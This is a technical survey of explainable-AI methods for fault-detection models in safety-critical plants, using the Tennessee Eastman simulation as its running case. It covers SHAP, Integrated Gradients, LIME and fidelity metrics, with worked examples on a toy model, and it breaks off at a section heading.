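# Fidelity Tests and Operator-Trust Studies of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Industry

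## Explanations of predictive models in plants where errors can cause harm

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a group of techniques for showing why a machine-learning model produced an output. Chemical plants, power stations and similar facilities use machine-learning models to detect abnormal conditions, diagnose faults and forecast failures. Many are neural networks or large collections of decision trees, and nobody can read the reason for an alarm from their internal numbers. An explanation method supplies a reason separately, most often by scoring each sensor reading's contribution to the alarm. This set of scores is called an attribution.

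*Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2026) applies two explanation methods to a neural network that sorts readings from a simulated chemical plant into fault types. In one fault, the temperature of the water entering the reactor's cooling circuit starts to vary. The network identifies this fault with 99% accuracy, and both methods give their three highest scores to the same signals: the reactor temperature, the temperature of the cooling water as it leaves the reactor, and the control system's command to the cooling-water valve. In a working plant, an operator who saw this alarm would have to choose between cutting the feed, looking for trouble in the cooling supply, and leaving the automatic controls to absorb the disturbance. Intervening unnecessarily reduces production and can upset a stable plant, while failing to intervene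 when needed can let the reactor overheat.

The three signals all belong to the right circuit, but the list omits the actual cause. An attribution can only assign importance to inputs that the model receives, and the measurement tables in *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* (dos Santos, Rocha and Krohling, 2025) include the temperature of the outgoing cooling water but no reading for the incoming water. Gravanis and colleagues found the same three signals prominent across the faults that act on the reactor, including a sticking cooling-water valve. The signal names alone would therefore give an operator little help in checking the model's label and ruling out that fault.

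### Which plants, which models, which readers

A plant counts as safety-critical here if a wrong decision in its control room can injure people or release dangerous material or energy. Such plants include chemical plants, refineries, nuclear plants and conventional power stations. *Human Factors Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Applications for Nuclear Power Plants*, a paper from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, describes nuclear generation as critical infrastructure in which new AI tools would have to maintain an already high level of reliability.

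The closest available evidence comes from mining, pulp mills, factory inspection and air traffic control, and it is indirect. Pulp mills and ore-processing plants have control rooms and sensor data much like those of a chemical plant, but usually less is at stake in a single decision. Factory inspectors mostly risk letting a defective part through. Air traffic controllers carry as much responsibility as plant operators, but their job is to keep aircraft apart, so findings about them may not apply to people monitoring a reactor.

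Fault-detection models monitor the plant's signals, often several hundred of them, and raise an alarm when the signals become abnormal. Diagnosis models name the type of fault. Forecasting models predict events that will need a response, such as foaming or flaring (the burning-off of excess gas), or predict a pump failure early enough for someone to plan the repair. Kotriwala, Kloepper and colleagues (2021), in *XAI for Operations in the Process Industry*, list the users of each kind of model, based partly on their project experience at ABB, a maker of industrial automation. Operators use all three kinds. They have the least time because they handle short-term problems, and their expertise depends heavily on how long they have worked at that plant. Process and automation engineers have a stronger theoretical background and can usually take longer over a diagnosis. Maintenance engineers look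 further ahead and know enough about the equipment to judge whether a forecast makes sense.

The ABB list does not include safety assessors, who must decide whether a plant may use a model at all. They need to know how the model's explanations behave across many cases, including rare ones, whereas an operator needs the explanation on the screen.

In most of these uses, a person makes the decision, using the model's output as advice. Kotriwala and colleagues note that operators already switch off advanced control software when they lose confidence in it, and expect them to do the same with unexplained machine-learning models. They present this as a thesis that still needs evidence. In 2021, they knew of only one publication that had measured how long a person takes to understand an explanation, even though the explanations are meant for people with little time.

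### The Tennessee Eastman process

The plant in the opening case is the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulation that Downs and Vogel published in 1993 as a test problem for control engineers. It has five main units. A reactor turns gaseous feeds into two products and a by-product, a condenser cools the output, a separator splits vapour from liquid, a compressor returns the vapour to the reactor, and a stripper removes unreacted material from the liquid. Dos Santos and colleagues count 41 measurements and 11 control settings, for a total of 52 variables. Nineteen of the measurements are chemical analyses that arrive only every six or fifteen minutes, with a delay of the same length. The simulation also comes with 20 predefined disturbances, including sudden steps, random variation, slow drift and sticking valves. The cooling-water fault above is number 11. Researchers like the simulation because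 they know exactly which disturbance they introduced. Its automatic controls respond to faults as real ones would, so a fault in one place also shows up in the valve settings that compensate for it. The simulation has no human operator and no physical materials that could leak.

### How the explanation methods work

The main methods are post-hoc, meaning that they explain a model after it has been trained. To find what the reactor temperature contributed to an alarm, most of them compare the model's output with the output it would have given without that reading. But a network built for 52 inputs cannot run on 51, so the missing reading has to be replaced with another value, such as an average over past data or the value during normal running. Different choices of replacement value give different explanations. The mathematical survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey,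 2026) concludes that no attribution method is free of such assumptions.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the inputs and the payoff is the model's output. With no readings available, the best guess at the output is its average. SHAP then reveals the readings one at a time and notes how far each one moves the guess. The order makes a difference, since an odd valve setting may mean little until the reactor temperature joins it, so SHAP averages the movement over every possible order. The score of input *i* is

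$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where *N* is the set of all *d* inputs, *S* is a group of inputs that come before *i*, and *v(S)* is the model's expected output given only the readings in *S*. The bracket holds the movement that *i* causes on joining the group. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings in which exactly that group comes first. Added together, the scores equal the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output. With 52 inputs there are about 4.5 quadrillion possible groups, so in practice software estimates the scores, commonly from a sample of the groups.

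Calculating *v(S)* requires care. A common shortcut fills in the missing readings from past data as if they were independent of the known ones. In a plant under automatic control, temperatures and valve settings change together, so the shortcut can give the model a state that the plant could never reach. Kotriwala and colleagues raise this problem for sensor signals and say its effect on the scores is unclear.

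Integrated Gradients, the other method in the opening case, comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It never removes an input. It starts from a baseline, which is a complete set of neutral readings, and moves all the readings together in a straight line to their values at the time of the alarm. At each point on the way it measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each input, and it adds up those responses:

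$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

*F* is the model, *x* the actual readings, *x′* the baseline, and *α* the fraction of the way from *x′* to *x*. The scores sum to *F(x)* − *F(x′)*, the full change in the output. The method needs a model with usable gradients, so it works with neural networks but not with ensembles of decision trees. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the model's score is close to zero. For a fault detector, steady normal running would be the natural choice.

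The credit Integrated Gradients gives each input can depend heavily on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two signals, both equal to 1. If both signals are 0 in the baseline, each gets half the credit. If the first signal is already 1 in the baseline, the second gets all of it. Neither result is a mistake, because each explains the same output relative to a different baseline. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley average can also disagree when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, show this with a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. When the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3), Integrated Gradients credits the first input with the whole change, while the Shapley average splits it evenly. They call a preference between the two methods somewhat subjective.

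*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME, which approximates the model near a single case with a surrogate simple enough for a person to read. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, runs the original model on each, gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the case, and fits a short weighted sum of the inputs to the results. The weights in this sum serve as the explanation. The method can be applied to any model, but if the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the case, no weighted sum will approximate it well. Kotriwala and colleagues cite poor results for LIME on time series, most likely because such data have so many inputs and the surrogate is linear.

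For photographs, such as those from an inspection camera, the explanation is often a heatmap laid over the picture. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) compute one for convolutional networks, which pass an image through successive layers of pattern detectors. Their method takes the last of these layers, weights each detector's map by how strongly the score for the chosen class responds to it, adds the maps together and keeps only the positive values. The resulting heatmap is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells for the whole picture on two of the standard networks they discuss, so it can mark the area around a hairline crack but cannot trace it.

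Autoencoders offer a simpler explanation. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses the plant's readings into a few numbers and then reconstructs the readings from them. Engineers train it on fault-free data, so that it reconstructs normal states well and unfamiliar ones badly, and set an alarm to sound when the reconstruction error passes a threshold. *Control theoretically explainable application of autoencoder methods to fault detection* (2022) describes this procedure. The total error combines the errors on individual sensors, so anyone can look up which sensors contributed most. *Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection and Explained Fault Localization in Industrial Cooling Systems* (2022) does this for a large cooling system and uses a look-up table to match the sensors with the largest errors to the affected subsystem.

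Even exactly calculated contributions can identify the wrong instrument as faulty. *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (2022) describes how, in PCA, an older linear technique, a fault in one variable also raises the contributions of others, an effect known as smearing. An autoencoder can have the same problem because it uses readings from all the sensors to reconstruct each one.

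### Does it describe the model, the plant, or neither?

When smearing occurs, the error per sensor correctly identifies what set off the alarm but not what broke. Any explanation in a control room therefore raises three separate questions: whether it accurately describes the model, whether it accurately describes the plant, and whether it helps the operator.

An explanation's fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how accurately it describes what the model did. Its plausibility is how well it agrees with what a knowledgeable person expects. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) wrote about models that process language, but their case for keeping fidelity and plausibility separate holds for any model. They argue that people looking at an explanation can judge whether it seems right but not whether it is faithful, because anyone who already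 understood how the model worked would not need an explanation.

The plausibility of an explanation is a poor guide to whether it describes the model correctly. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that distinguished newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME picked out words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the implausible explanation was apparently correct, and the model had learned an accidental pattern in the data. An engineer who dismissed the explanation would have missed this flaw in the model. An engineer could equally make the opposite error and blame a sound model for an odd attribution produced by a faulty explanation method. Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test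 that could reliably distinguish the two cases.

Gravanis and colleagues checked their attributions against the physics of each fault. This tests plausibility, but makes it hard to settle disagreements such as the one over fault 8, a random change in the composition of a feed. Integrated Gradients gave its highest score to the reactor's cooling-water outlet, and SHAP to the work done by the compressor. Gravanis and colleagues lean towards SHAP because the signals it chose strayed further from normal. Those deviations show how the plant behaved, but the network may have relied on either signal or both.

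Sometimes the version of a method determines whether an explanation describes the model or the plant. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two versions of Shapley values that differ in how they fill in missing inputs. The interventional version breaks the links between inputs, so an input that the model never uses gets a score of zero. The observational version keeps the links, so an unused input can get a nonzero score if it is correlated with a used one. In a model of mortality that had no access to body mass index, the observational version still gave body mass index a nonzero score. Chen and colleagues prefer the interventional version for explaining a model and the observational one for learning about the world behind the data. Software that offers SHAP scores to a plant already uses one of these versions, even if its users don't know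 it.

A plant fault does not always have one obvious root cause. *An Order-Invariant and Interpretable Hierarchical Dilated Convolution Neural Network* (2023) counts the reactor temperature as the true root cause of fault 11, but the simulator's definition places the disturbance in the cooling-water supply, and the reactor temperature only shows its effect. Most attribution methods also measure association, and Sarpong and Commey warn that the scores support conclusions about causes only under assumptions that studies rarely state.

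A hypothetical version of the cooling-water fault shows how much the answers can differ. In this version, the supply is warming and the model correctly raises an alarm. But the model based the alarm on the compressor's power draw, because cooling faults happened to coincide with heavy compressor load in its training data.

If the explanation names the compressor, it describes the model with perfect fidelity but is wrong about the plant, because the compressor is in good order. This harms the operator, who either spends ten minutes checking a healthy machine or dismisses a correct alarm as nonsense.

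An explanation can correctly name the cooling circuit as the source of a fault but misdescribe what the model relied on to predict it. The explanation may also be useless if an ordinary high-temperature alarm has already sent the operator to that circuit and the operator needs to know whether the valve or the supply is to blame.

An explanation could improve an operator's decisions without describing either the model or the plant. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. A similar display for the reactor would highlight arbitrary but plausible signals, such as the stripper level, when an alarm was genuine, and obviously irrelevant ones when it was false. The operator would make better decisions by following the alarms with plausible explanations, although nothing on the display was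 true of the model or the plant. No real system is that extreme, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any correlation between how plausible the explanations look and how often the model is right will improve people's performance to some degree. They therefore rule out user performance as evidence of fidelity.

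## How fidelity is measured

Evidence of an explanation's fidelity has to come from the model itself, because neither the explanation's plausibility nor an operator's performance can establish fidelity. Most fidelity tests change some of the model's inputs, rerun the model, and compare the new output with what the explanation implied. The tests differ in which inputs are changed, which replacement values are used, and which response counts as a success.

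*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces these differences to an ambiguity in the explanations. If the reactor temperature gets a score of 3.5, that could mean that the output would fall by 3.5 without the temperature, or only that the temperature ranks above the other signals. It could also mean that the temperature is one of a few signals that together would be enough to raise the alarm. Each measure tests one of these meanings, and two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

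A model small enough to calculate by hand shows how the measures work. Its alarm score is

$$f = 2T + P + 3TP$$

where *T* is a temperature and *P* a pressure, both rescaled. The model also receives a level reading *L* but ignores it. At the time of the alarm all three read 1, so the output is 6. With a replacement value of 0 for every input, the Shapley values are 3.5 for *T*, 2.5 for *P* and 0 for *L*. The term 3*TP* adds 3 only when both readings are present, so the Shapley rule splits it evenly between them.

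In the formulas below, *x* is the set of readings at the alarm, *φᵢ* is the score of input *i*, and *S* is a group of inputs. The notation $x_{\setminus S}$ means the readings with the inputs in *S* replaced, and $x_S$ means the readings with all inputs except those in *S* replaced.

### Deletion and insertion curves

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed the deletion test for image classifiers. They wanted a test without human judges because comparing explanations with human-drawn outlines can penalise correct ones. For example, if a network recognises a car by the road under it, an explanation that correctly shows this will score poorly against an outline of the car.

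The deletion test removes inputs one after another, starting with the highest score, and records the output after each step. If the explanation has found the inputs that the model relied on, the output should collapse early. The result is the area under the curve of output against the fraction of inputs removed:

$$\mathrm{Deletion}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{f(x_{\setminus S_{k-1}})+f(x_{\setminus S_k})}{2}$$

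Here *d* is the number of inputs and *Sₖ* is the set of the *k* highest-scored inputs. A lower result is better. The insertion test starts with every input set to its replacement value and restores the real readings, again from the highest score down. Its formula is the same with $x_{S_k}$ in place of $x_{\setminus S_k}$, and a higher result is better.

In the small model, the Shapley values rank *T* first, *P* second and *L* last. Removing *T* takes the output from 6 to 1, and then removing *P* takes it to 0. The table gives the areas for all six orders. The right-hand columns show the same test for another operating mode, in which the normal value of *T* is 1 and those of *P* and *L* are still 0.

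| Order of removal | Outputs, *T* replaced by 0 | Area | Outputs, *T* replaced by 1 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T, P, L | 6, 1, 0, 0 | 1.33 | 6, 6, 2, 2 | 4.00 |
| T, L, P | 6, 1, 1, 0 | 1.67 | 6, 6, 6, 2 | 5.33 |
| P, T, L | 6, 2, 0, 0 | 1.67 | 6, 2, 2, 2 | 2.67 |
| P, L, T | 6, 2, 2, 0 | 2.33 | 6, 2, 2, 2 | 2.67 |
| L, T, P | 6, 6, 1, 0 | 3.33 | 6, 6, 6, 2 | 5.33 |
| L, P, T | 6, 6, 2, 0 | 3.67 | 6, 6, 2, 2 | 4.00 |
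| Mean of all orders | | 2.33 | | 4.00 |

In the original mode, the order *T*, *P*, *L* scores 1.33 and *P*, *T*, *L* scores 1.67, where lower is better. In the other mode, the scores are 4.00 and 2.67, so the ranking reverses even though the model and the readings are the same. Removing *T* has no effect in this mode because its replacement value equals its reading.

The Shapley values recalculated for the other mode are 0 for *T*, 4 for *P* and 0 for *L*, which agrees with the new ranking. If a tester calculates the scores with one set of replacement values and runs the deletion test with another, the explanation can fail because the two sets differ. This mistake is easy to make in plants that run in several modes, since an average over past data may not match normal running in any of them.

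Both tests also assume that the output changes because the model has lost information, not because the altered input looks strange. Petsiuk and colleagues saw that when they restored an oval patch of a picture onto a plain background, a classifier could mistake the shape for a balloon, so they started insertion from a blurred picture. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier could fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

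Both areas depend only on the ranking of the scores. Scores of 3.5, 2.5 and 0 give the same areas as scores of 100, 1 and 0, so a good result does not show that the sizes of the bars on an operator's display are meaningful. Some studies report the average drop in output instead of the average output, and call it the area over the perturbation curve. With the same steps and replacement values, this measure ranks explanations identically, but higher values are better.

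### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

A control-room display usually has space for a few signals. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency test such a short list directly. They come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language models that must point to the words behind their answers. For a list *R*,

$$\mathrm{Comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus R}),\qquad \mathrm{Sufficiency}=f(x)-f(x_R)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in output when the listed inputs are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only the listed inputs remain, so lower is better, despite the name. In the original mode of the small model, a list containing only *T* has a comprehensiveness of 5 and a sufficiency of 4. A list containing only *P* scores 4 and 5, so *T* is the better choice on both measures.

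A list of all three inputs would score a perfect 6 and 0, even though it includes the level sensor, which the model ignores, so comparisons make sense only between lists of the same length. *ERASER* sets the list length to the average length of the passages that human annotators marked, and also averages the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. A plant has no such annotations, but the number of signals on the operator's screen would be a reasonable length.

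A text model can accept a shorter text, but a model with 52 plant variables needs a value for each one. A sufficiency test of a three-signal list therefore has to replace the other 49 readings with artificial values. A comprehensiveness test of the same list replaces only three, so it stays much closer to the real plant state.

Shanklin and colleagues also describe a gentler variant, the prediction gap, which adds random noise to the highest-scored inputs and averages the absolute change in output. A larger change is better. A companion measure adds noise to the remaining inputs, where a smaller change is better. Noise about the size of a normal fluctuation may keep the plant state believable, but it will not show what happens when a signal goes from faulty to normal.

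### Why a test needs a random order

An area of 2.67 is worse than the average of 2.33 in the small model's first mode but the best possible result in its second, so an area has to be compared with the average for its mode. Removing enough inputs in any order will usually disturb a model, so a test has to show that the explanation's order disturbs it faster than a random one would. In the second mode, the order *T*, *P*, *L* scores exactly 4.00, the average over all orders, so it is no better than chance.

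One task in *ERASER* is to check a claim against a source text. Explanations based on the model's attention weights, which show how strongly it weights each word internally, have a comprehensiveness of 0.037 on this task, compared with 0.034 for randomly assigned word scores and 0.212 for LIME. Without the random baseline, 0.037 could be mistaken for weak evidence of fidelity.

*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026) uses the gap to a random order as its main result. The model is a neural network that forecasts grocery sales, which is not a safety-critical task, but the paper's adaptation of the deletion test to forecasts is useful. A forecast has no class probability that should fall, and removing a reading may move the forecast up or down. The deletion curve therefore tracks the size of the change, so a higher curve is better, whereas in the original test a lower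 one is. A study of pump-failure forecasts would face the same choice.

Over 30 sales series, the explanations beat a random order by a mean of 0.217 for deletion and 0.271 for insertion, and both gaps were well above zero in a statistical test. The standard deviations between series were 0.24 and 0.44, both larger than the mean gaps, so the explanations may have done no better than a random order for some individual forecasts. An operator handling a single alarm cannot tell from an average whether the explanation on the screen is one of the bad ones.

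A random order is also an easy baseline to beat. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses a stronger one, RISE, the explanation method that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced together with their tests. RISE covers random parts of an image, records the model's confidence each time, and averages the masks, weighted by confidence. The audit uses 4,000 masks per image. If RISE matches a method designed around the network's internal structure, then access to that structure has added nothing to fidelity. The comparison may favor RISE, because both RISE and the deletion test work by masking parts of the image.

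### Scores that should match the size of the change

Faithfulness correlation takes the sizes of the scores into account. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, fix a group size, draw random groups of that size, replace the inputs in each group and record the drop in output. They then correlate the drops with the summed scores:

$$\mathrm{corr}_{S}\left(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\; f(x)-f(x_{\setminus S})\right)$$

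The result lies between −1 and 1, and higher is better. In the small model with groups of one, the scores are 3.5, 2.5 and 0, the drops are 5, 4 and 0, and the correlation is 0.996. With groups of two, the correlation is 0.971. With 52 plant variables there are about 2.6 million groups of five, so a test can only sample them. Bhatt and colleagues warn that the resulting estimate may be inaccurate.

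The main assumption is that a linear relation between scores and drops is good enough. Multiplying every score by ten does not change the correlation, and neither does adding 100 to every score when the group size is fixed. In the small model, the level sensor could have a score of 100, next to 103.5 for *T* and 102.5 for *P*, and the correlation would still be 0.996.

Several related measures have confusingly similar names. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for document-reading models, uses "faithfulness estimation" for the version that removes one group of inputs at a time. Its "monotonicity correlation" compares ranks instead of sizes, so the relation between a score and its effect need not be linear.

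Infidelity does penalise scores of the wrong size. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat an attribution as a prediction of how the output will respond to a change *I* in the inputs, and average the squared error over many such changes:

$$\mathrm{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\right]$$

Lower infidelity is better, and zero is perfect. The product $I^{\top}\phi$ multiplies each score by the change in its input, so the scores must be per unit of input. SHAP scores are contributions to the output, so a tester must first divide each one by the difference between the reading and its replacement value. In the small model every difference is 1, so dividing changes nothing.

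The choice of *I* can determine which explanation has the lower infidelity. If the test removes one reading at a time, the real drops are 5, 4 and 0. The Shapley values predict drops of 3.5, 2.5 and 0, so their infidelity is 1.5, while an explanation that uses the real drops as its scores has an infidelity of zero. If the test removes all three readings together, the real drop is 6. The Shapley values predict this correctly and have an infidelity of zero, while the other explanation predicts a drop of 9 and has an infidelity of 9.

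Yeh and colleagues prove more general results of this kind. For tiny changes to single inputs, the explanation with the lowest possible infidelity is the model's gradient. For changes to groups of inputs drawn with a particular weighting, it is the Shapley values. The tester's choice of changes therefore partly determines which explanation scores best, and a low infidelity is informative only if those changes resemble ones that matter in the plant.

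When *I* is the whole distance from the replacement values to the readings, zero infidelity amounts to the sum check:

$$\sum_{i}\phi_i=f(x)-f(x')$$

where *x′* is the complete set of replacement values. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) lists this under fidelity as "summation-to-delta". It is a pass-or-fail test, or a measure of error where smaller is better. SHAP and Integrated Gradients pass by construction if the software calculates them accurately, so for these methods the check can reveal a calculation error but says nothing about whether they credit the right inputs. In the small model, scores of 2, 2 and 2 add up to 6 as required and give a third of the credit to a sensor that the model ignores.

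Kechyn's sales explanations also add up exactly. The method starts from replacement values, restores the real inputs group by group in a fixed order, and credits each group with the change it causes. The changes add up to the full difference in any order, but each group's credit depends on the order. In the small model, restoring *T* first credits *T* with 2 and *P* with 4, while restoring *P* first credits *T* with 5 and *P* with 1. Kechyn's deletion and insertion results seem to concern a different set of scores, because they varied with the random background data of a SHAP calculation, which the group-by-group method does not use.

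### Agreement between a surrogate and the model

Some authors reserve the word "fidelity" for how well a surrogate, such as LIME's weighted sum, agrees with the model, and *Explaining and visualizing black-box models through counterfactual paths* (2023) describes this as its main use. For a surrogate *g* and test points *z* near *x*, a simple version is

$$1-\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\bigl|f(z)-g(z)\bigr|$$

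Fidelity scores have a maximum of 1, and higher is better. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (2024) adapts the fidelity formula to image explanations without a surrogate. The adapted formula compares the model's score for an image with its score for the same image after dimming the parts the explanation marks as unimportant.

Agreement depends on where the test points lie. A surrogate can match the model closely on points very near the alarm and fail a few degrees away. It can also match while using the wrong inputs, particularly when sensors move together. Suppose the temperature and pressure in the small model are always equal, and the tester draws test points only from such states. Then the surrogate *g* = 9*P* − 3 stays within 0.03 of the model as both readings vary between 0.9 and 1.1, even though it never uses the temperature, which has the larger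 effect in the model.

### Changing the model instead of the readings

Remove-and-retrain is a response to the objection that a model may react to an unnatural input and not to the missing information. Sarpong and Commey describe the procedure. The tester removes the highest-scored share of inputs from every case in the data, trains a new model on what remains, and measures its accuracy. A second new model learns from data with the same share removed at random. With *A* for accuracy after retraining, the result is

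$$A(\text{random }k\%\text{ removed})-A(\text{top }k\%\text{ removed})$$

and higher is better. Because the new model has seen replacement values throughout its training, they no longer surprise it. A mirror-image version keeps only the highest-scored inputs and checks whether a new model can still learn the task from them.

Remove-and-retrain tests a new model, trained without the inputs that an explanation ranked as important, rather than the model that raised the alarm. If a reactor has two thermometers and the original model used only the first, a new model trained without the first can switch to the second and lose no accuracy. The first thermometer would then look unimportant in the test, even though the explanation was right that the original model relied on it. The method assumes that the new model needs the same inputs the original used, which is often doubtful in a plant with redundant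 instruments. It also takes a lot of computation, since every share of removed inputs requires another round of training, and it evaluates an explanation method over a whole dataset rather than for a single alarm.

Weight randomisation takes less computation. The tester replaces the network's learned weights with random values, either one layer at a time or cumulatively, and explains the same case again. The test compares the original explanation, *φ*(*f*, *x*), with the new one, *φ*(*f*\*, *x*), where *f*\* is the randomised network, for example by rank correlation. Lower similarity is better, because an explanation that stays the same after all the learned weights are replaced cannot describe what the network learned. In a related test, the tester trains a second model on the same readings with shuffled fault labels and again expects the explanation to change.

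Sarpong and Commey report that guided backpropagation, a heatmap method, failed the weight test. They consider passing necessary but not sufficient, because an explanation can change completely and still be wrong both before and after. Their table of published results has no entry under either test for LIME or for SHAP on tree ensembles. Tree ensembles have no layers of weights to scramble, but a tester could still shuffle the labels.

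### Stability is a separate property

Sensor readings always contain some noise, and a list of causes that reshuffles every few seconds would be hard to use. Yeh and colleagues measure this with max-sensitivity, the largest change in the scores for any set of readings *y* within a distance *r* of the actual ones:

$$\max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\bigl\|\phi(y)-\phi(x)\bigr\|$$

A lower score means a more stable explanation, and an explanation that never changes is the most stable. A display that attributed every alarm to reactor temperature would have a perfect score but no fidelity. A model may also switch abruptly from relying on one signal to relying on another at some threshold, and an accurate explanation must then switch too. Bhatt and colleagues partly allow for this by comparing only nearby cases that produce the same output.

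A study that reports only an explanation's stability has not tested its fidelity, although the two can improve together. Yeh and colleagues show that averaging an explanation over nearby inputs makes it more stable, and that moderate averaging often lowers its infidelity as well.

### Explanations in words

Large language models can turn attributions into sentences for an operator. These sentences have no scores to rank or add up, but they often imply how the model would behave if something were different. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) test these implications in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, using models that play the survival game Crafter. The models were each trained with different rewards. One seeks diamonds, another hoards items and a third avoids attacking monsters.

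A language model acting as evaluator reads an explanation of one of the player's decisions and writes five predictions. Each prediction consists of a claim from the explanation, an edit to the game state, and the action that the player should then take if the claim is true. The tester applies the edits and runs the player. The score is the share of predictions that match what the player does, so the evaluator does not decide which predictions are correct. When a person makes the predictions, researchers call the test forward simulation.

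In a plant, a text explanation might say that the model raised the alarm because of the compressor's power draw. If the explanation is faithful, setting the power draw to normal in the model's input and leaving everything else unchanged should make the alarm disappear.

Kim and colleagues use the same idea to improve explanations. Their system drafts a text, breaks it into claims, checks the doubtful ones by editing the state and running the player, and removes or rewrites those that fail. Over 41 scenarios its explanations scored 0.46, compared with 0.20 for the strongest alternative, a dashboard of raw outputs from explanation tools. A plain language model scored 0.14, even though another language model rated its fluency at 0.99, compared with 0.26 for the dashboard. Some of the system's advantage is expected, because it corrects its drafts with the same kind of experiment that produces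 the score.

Each explanation also has its own set of tests, so one that makes a few simple claims may get easier tests than one that describes the model's whole strategy. For this reason, Kim and colleagues report informativeness alongside fidelity and warn that 0.46 is not the proportion of true statements. The evaluator's general knowledge can also distort the result. If a language model's training has taught it that overheating reactors set off alarms, it will predict many alarms correctly without reading any explanation. A plant version of the test would need a comparison in which the evaluator predicts without an explanation.

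### Sensor readings, control loops and time lags

Deletion and insertion tests come from image classification, and comprehensiveness and sufficiency come from language processing. Covering part of a photograph leaves the rest unchanged, but the readings in a plant depend on one another through physics and automatic control, so removing one raises further problems.

A fidelity test that removes one input at a time can miss the importance of correlated inputs. Suppose a model raises an alarm if either of two thermometers on a reactor reads high, and both do. Replacing either reading with a normal value changes nothing, because the other still triggers the alarm. The test therefore finds that neither thermometer has any effect, although the model uses no other inputs. To detect the dependence, a test must replace both readings together.

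Control loops can hide a disturbance from the removal test. Suppose the cooling water supply slowly warms up and the controller opens the valve until the reactor temperature returns to its target. The model then receives a wide-open valve position and a normal temperature. It may rely heavily on the temperature reading, because a wide-open valve with a rising temperature would indicate failing cooling and require a different diagnosis. But the test replaces the reading with the same normal value, so removing it changes nothing. This is the second mode of the small model, where the replacement value of *T* equals its reading. SHAP or Integrated Gradients with the same replacement value would give the temperature a score of zero, and the removal test would confirm that score.

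Replacing the valve position instead creates an impossible state. With warm cooling water and a valve at its normal opening, the reactor would be hotter than the thermometer reading. The model's training data contain no such combination, so its output there is extrapolation, as Sarpong and Commey note. Fault detectors are especially vulnerable because they are designed to react to unusual combinations. An autoencoder that has learned how valve position and temperature normally vary together may raise its alarm score when a tester "removes" a faulty reading by replacing it with a normal one. The deletion curve then rises where it should fall, even if the explanation was right.

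Many plant models take a stretch of recent history as input. A model that uses 60 past values of each of 52 variables has 3,120 inputs. Removing one of them rarely matters, because the values just before and after it carry nearly the same information, much as the classifiers in Petsiuk and colleagues' tests could fill in a small blurred patch. The tester therefore has to remove whole blocks of time, and the length of the block can affect the result. The replacement values can also resemble a fault. Replacing ten minutes of a slowly drifting temperature with a constant average produces a sudden jump, a flat line and another jump. A fault-detection model may mistake the jumps for a step disturbance and the flat line for a stuck sensor.

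Because of time lags, a single event shows up at different times in different sensors. A change in the feed affects the reactor first, then the separator, and then the chemical analyses. If a fidelity test removes all readings from the same ten minutes, it may delete the cause and leave the delayed effects in the data. If it removes one sensor's whole history, the event still shows in the other sensors' data. To follow the disturbance through the plant, the test would have to shift the removed block for each sensor, which requires knowing the delays.

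Testers can avoid impossible states by choosing replacement values that fit the readings left in place, for example from past periods when the rest of the plant looked similar. This requires an additional model of the plant, whose accuracy must be checked separately. It also weakens the test, because a realistic replacement removes less information the more closely the plant's signals are linked. If temperature and pressure always move together, for example, the most realistic replacement for *T* when *P* is 1 is also 1, so removing *T* leaves the small model's output at 6.

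With a simulator such as the Tennessee Eastman process, a tester can rerun the same hours without the disturbance and use those readings as replacement values, which is impossible in a working plant. Each value is then realistic for its sensor and time, but halfway through a deletion test the model still receives a mixture of readings from the runs with and without the fault.

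## Tests of the fidelity measures themselves

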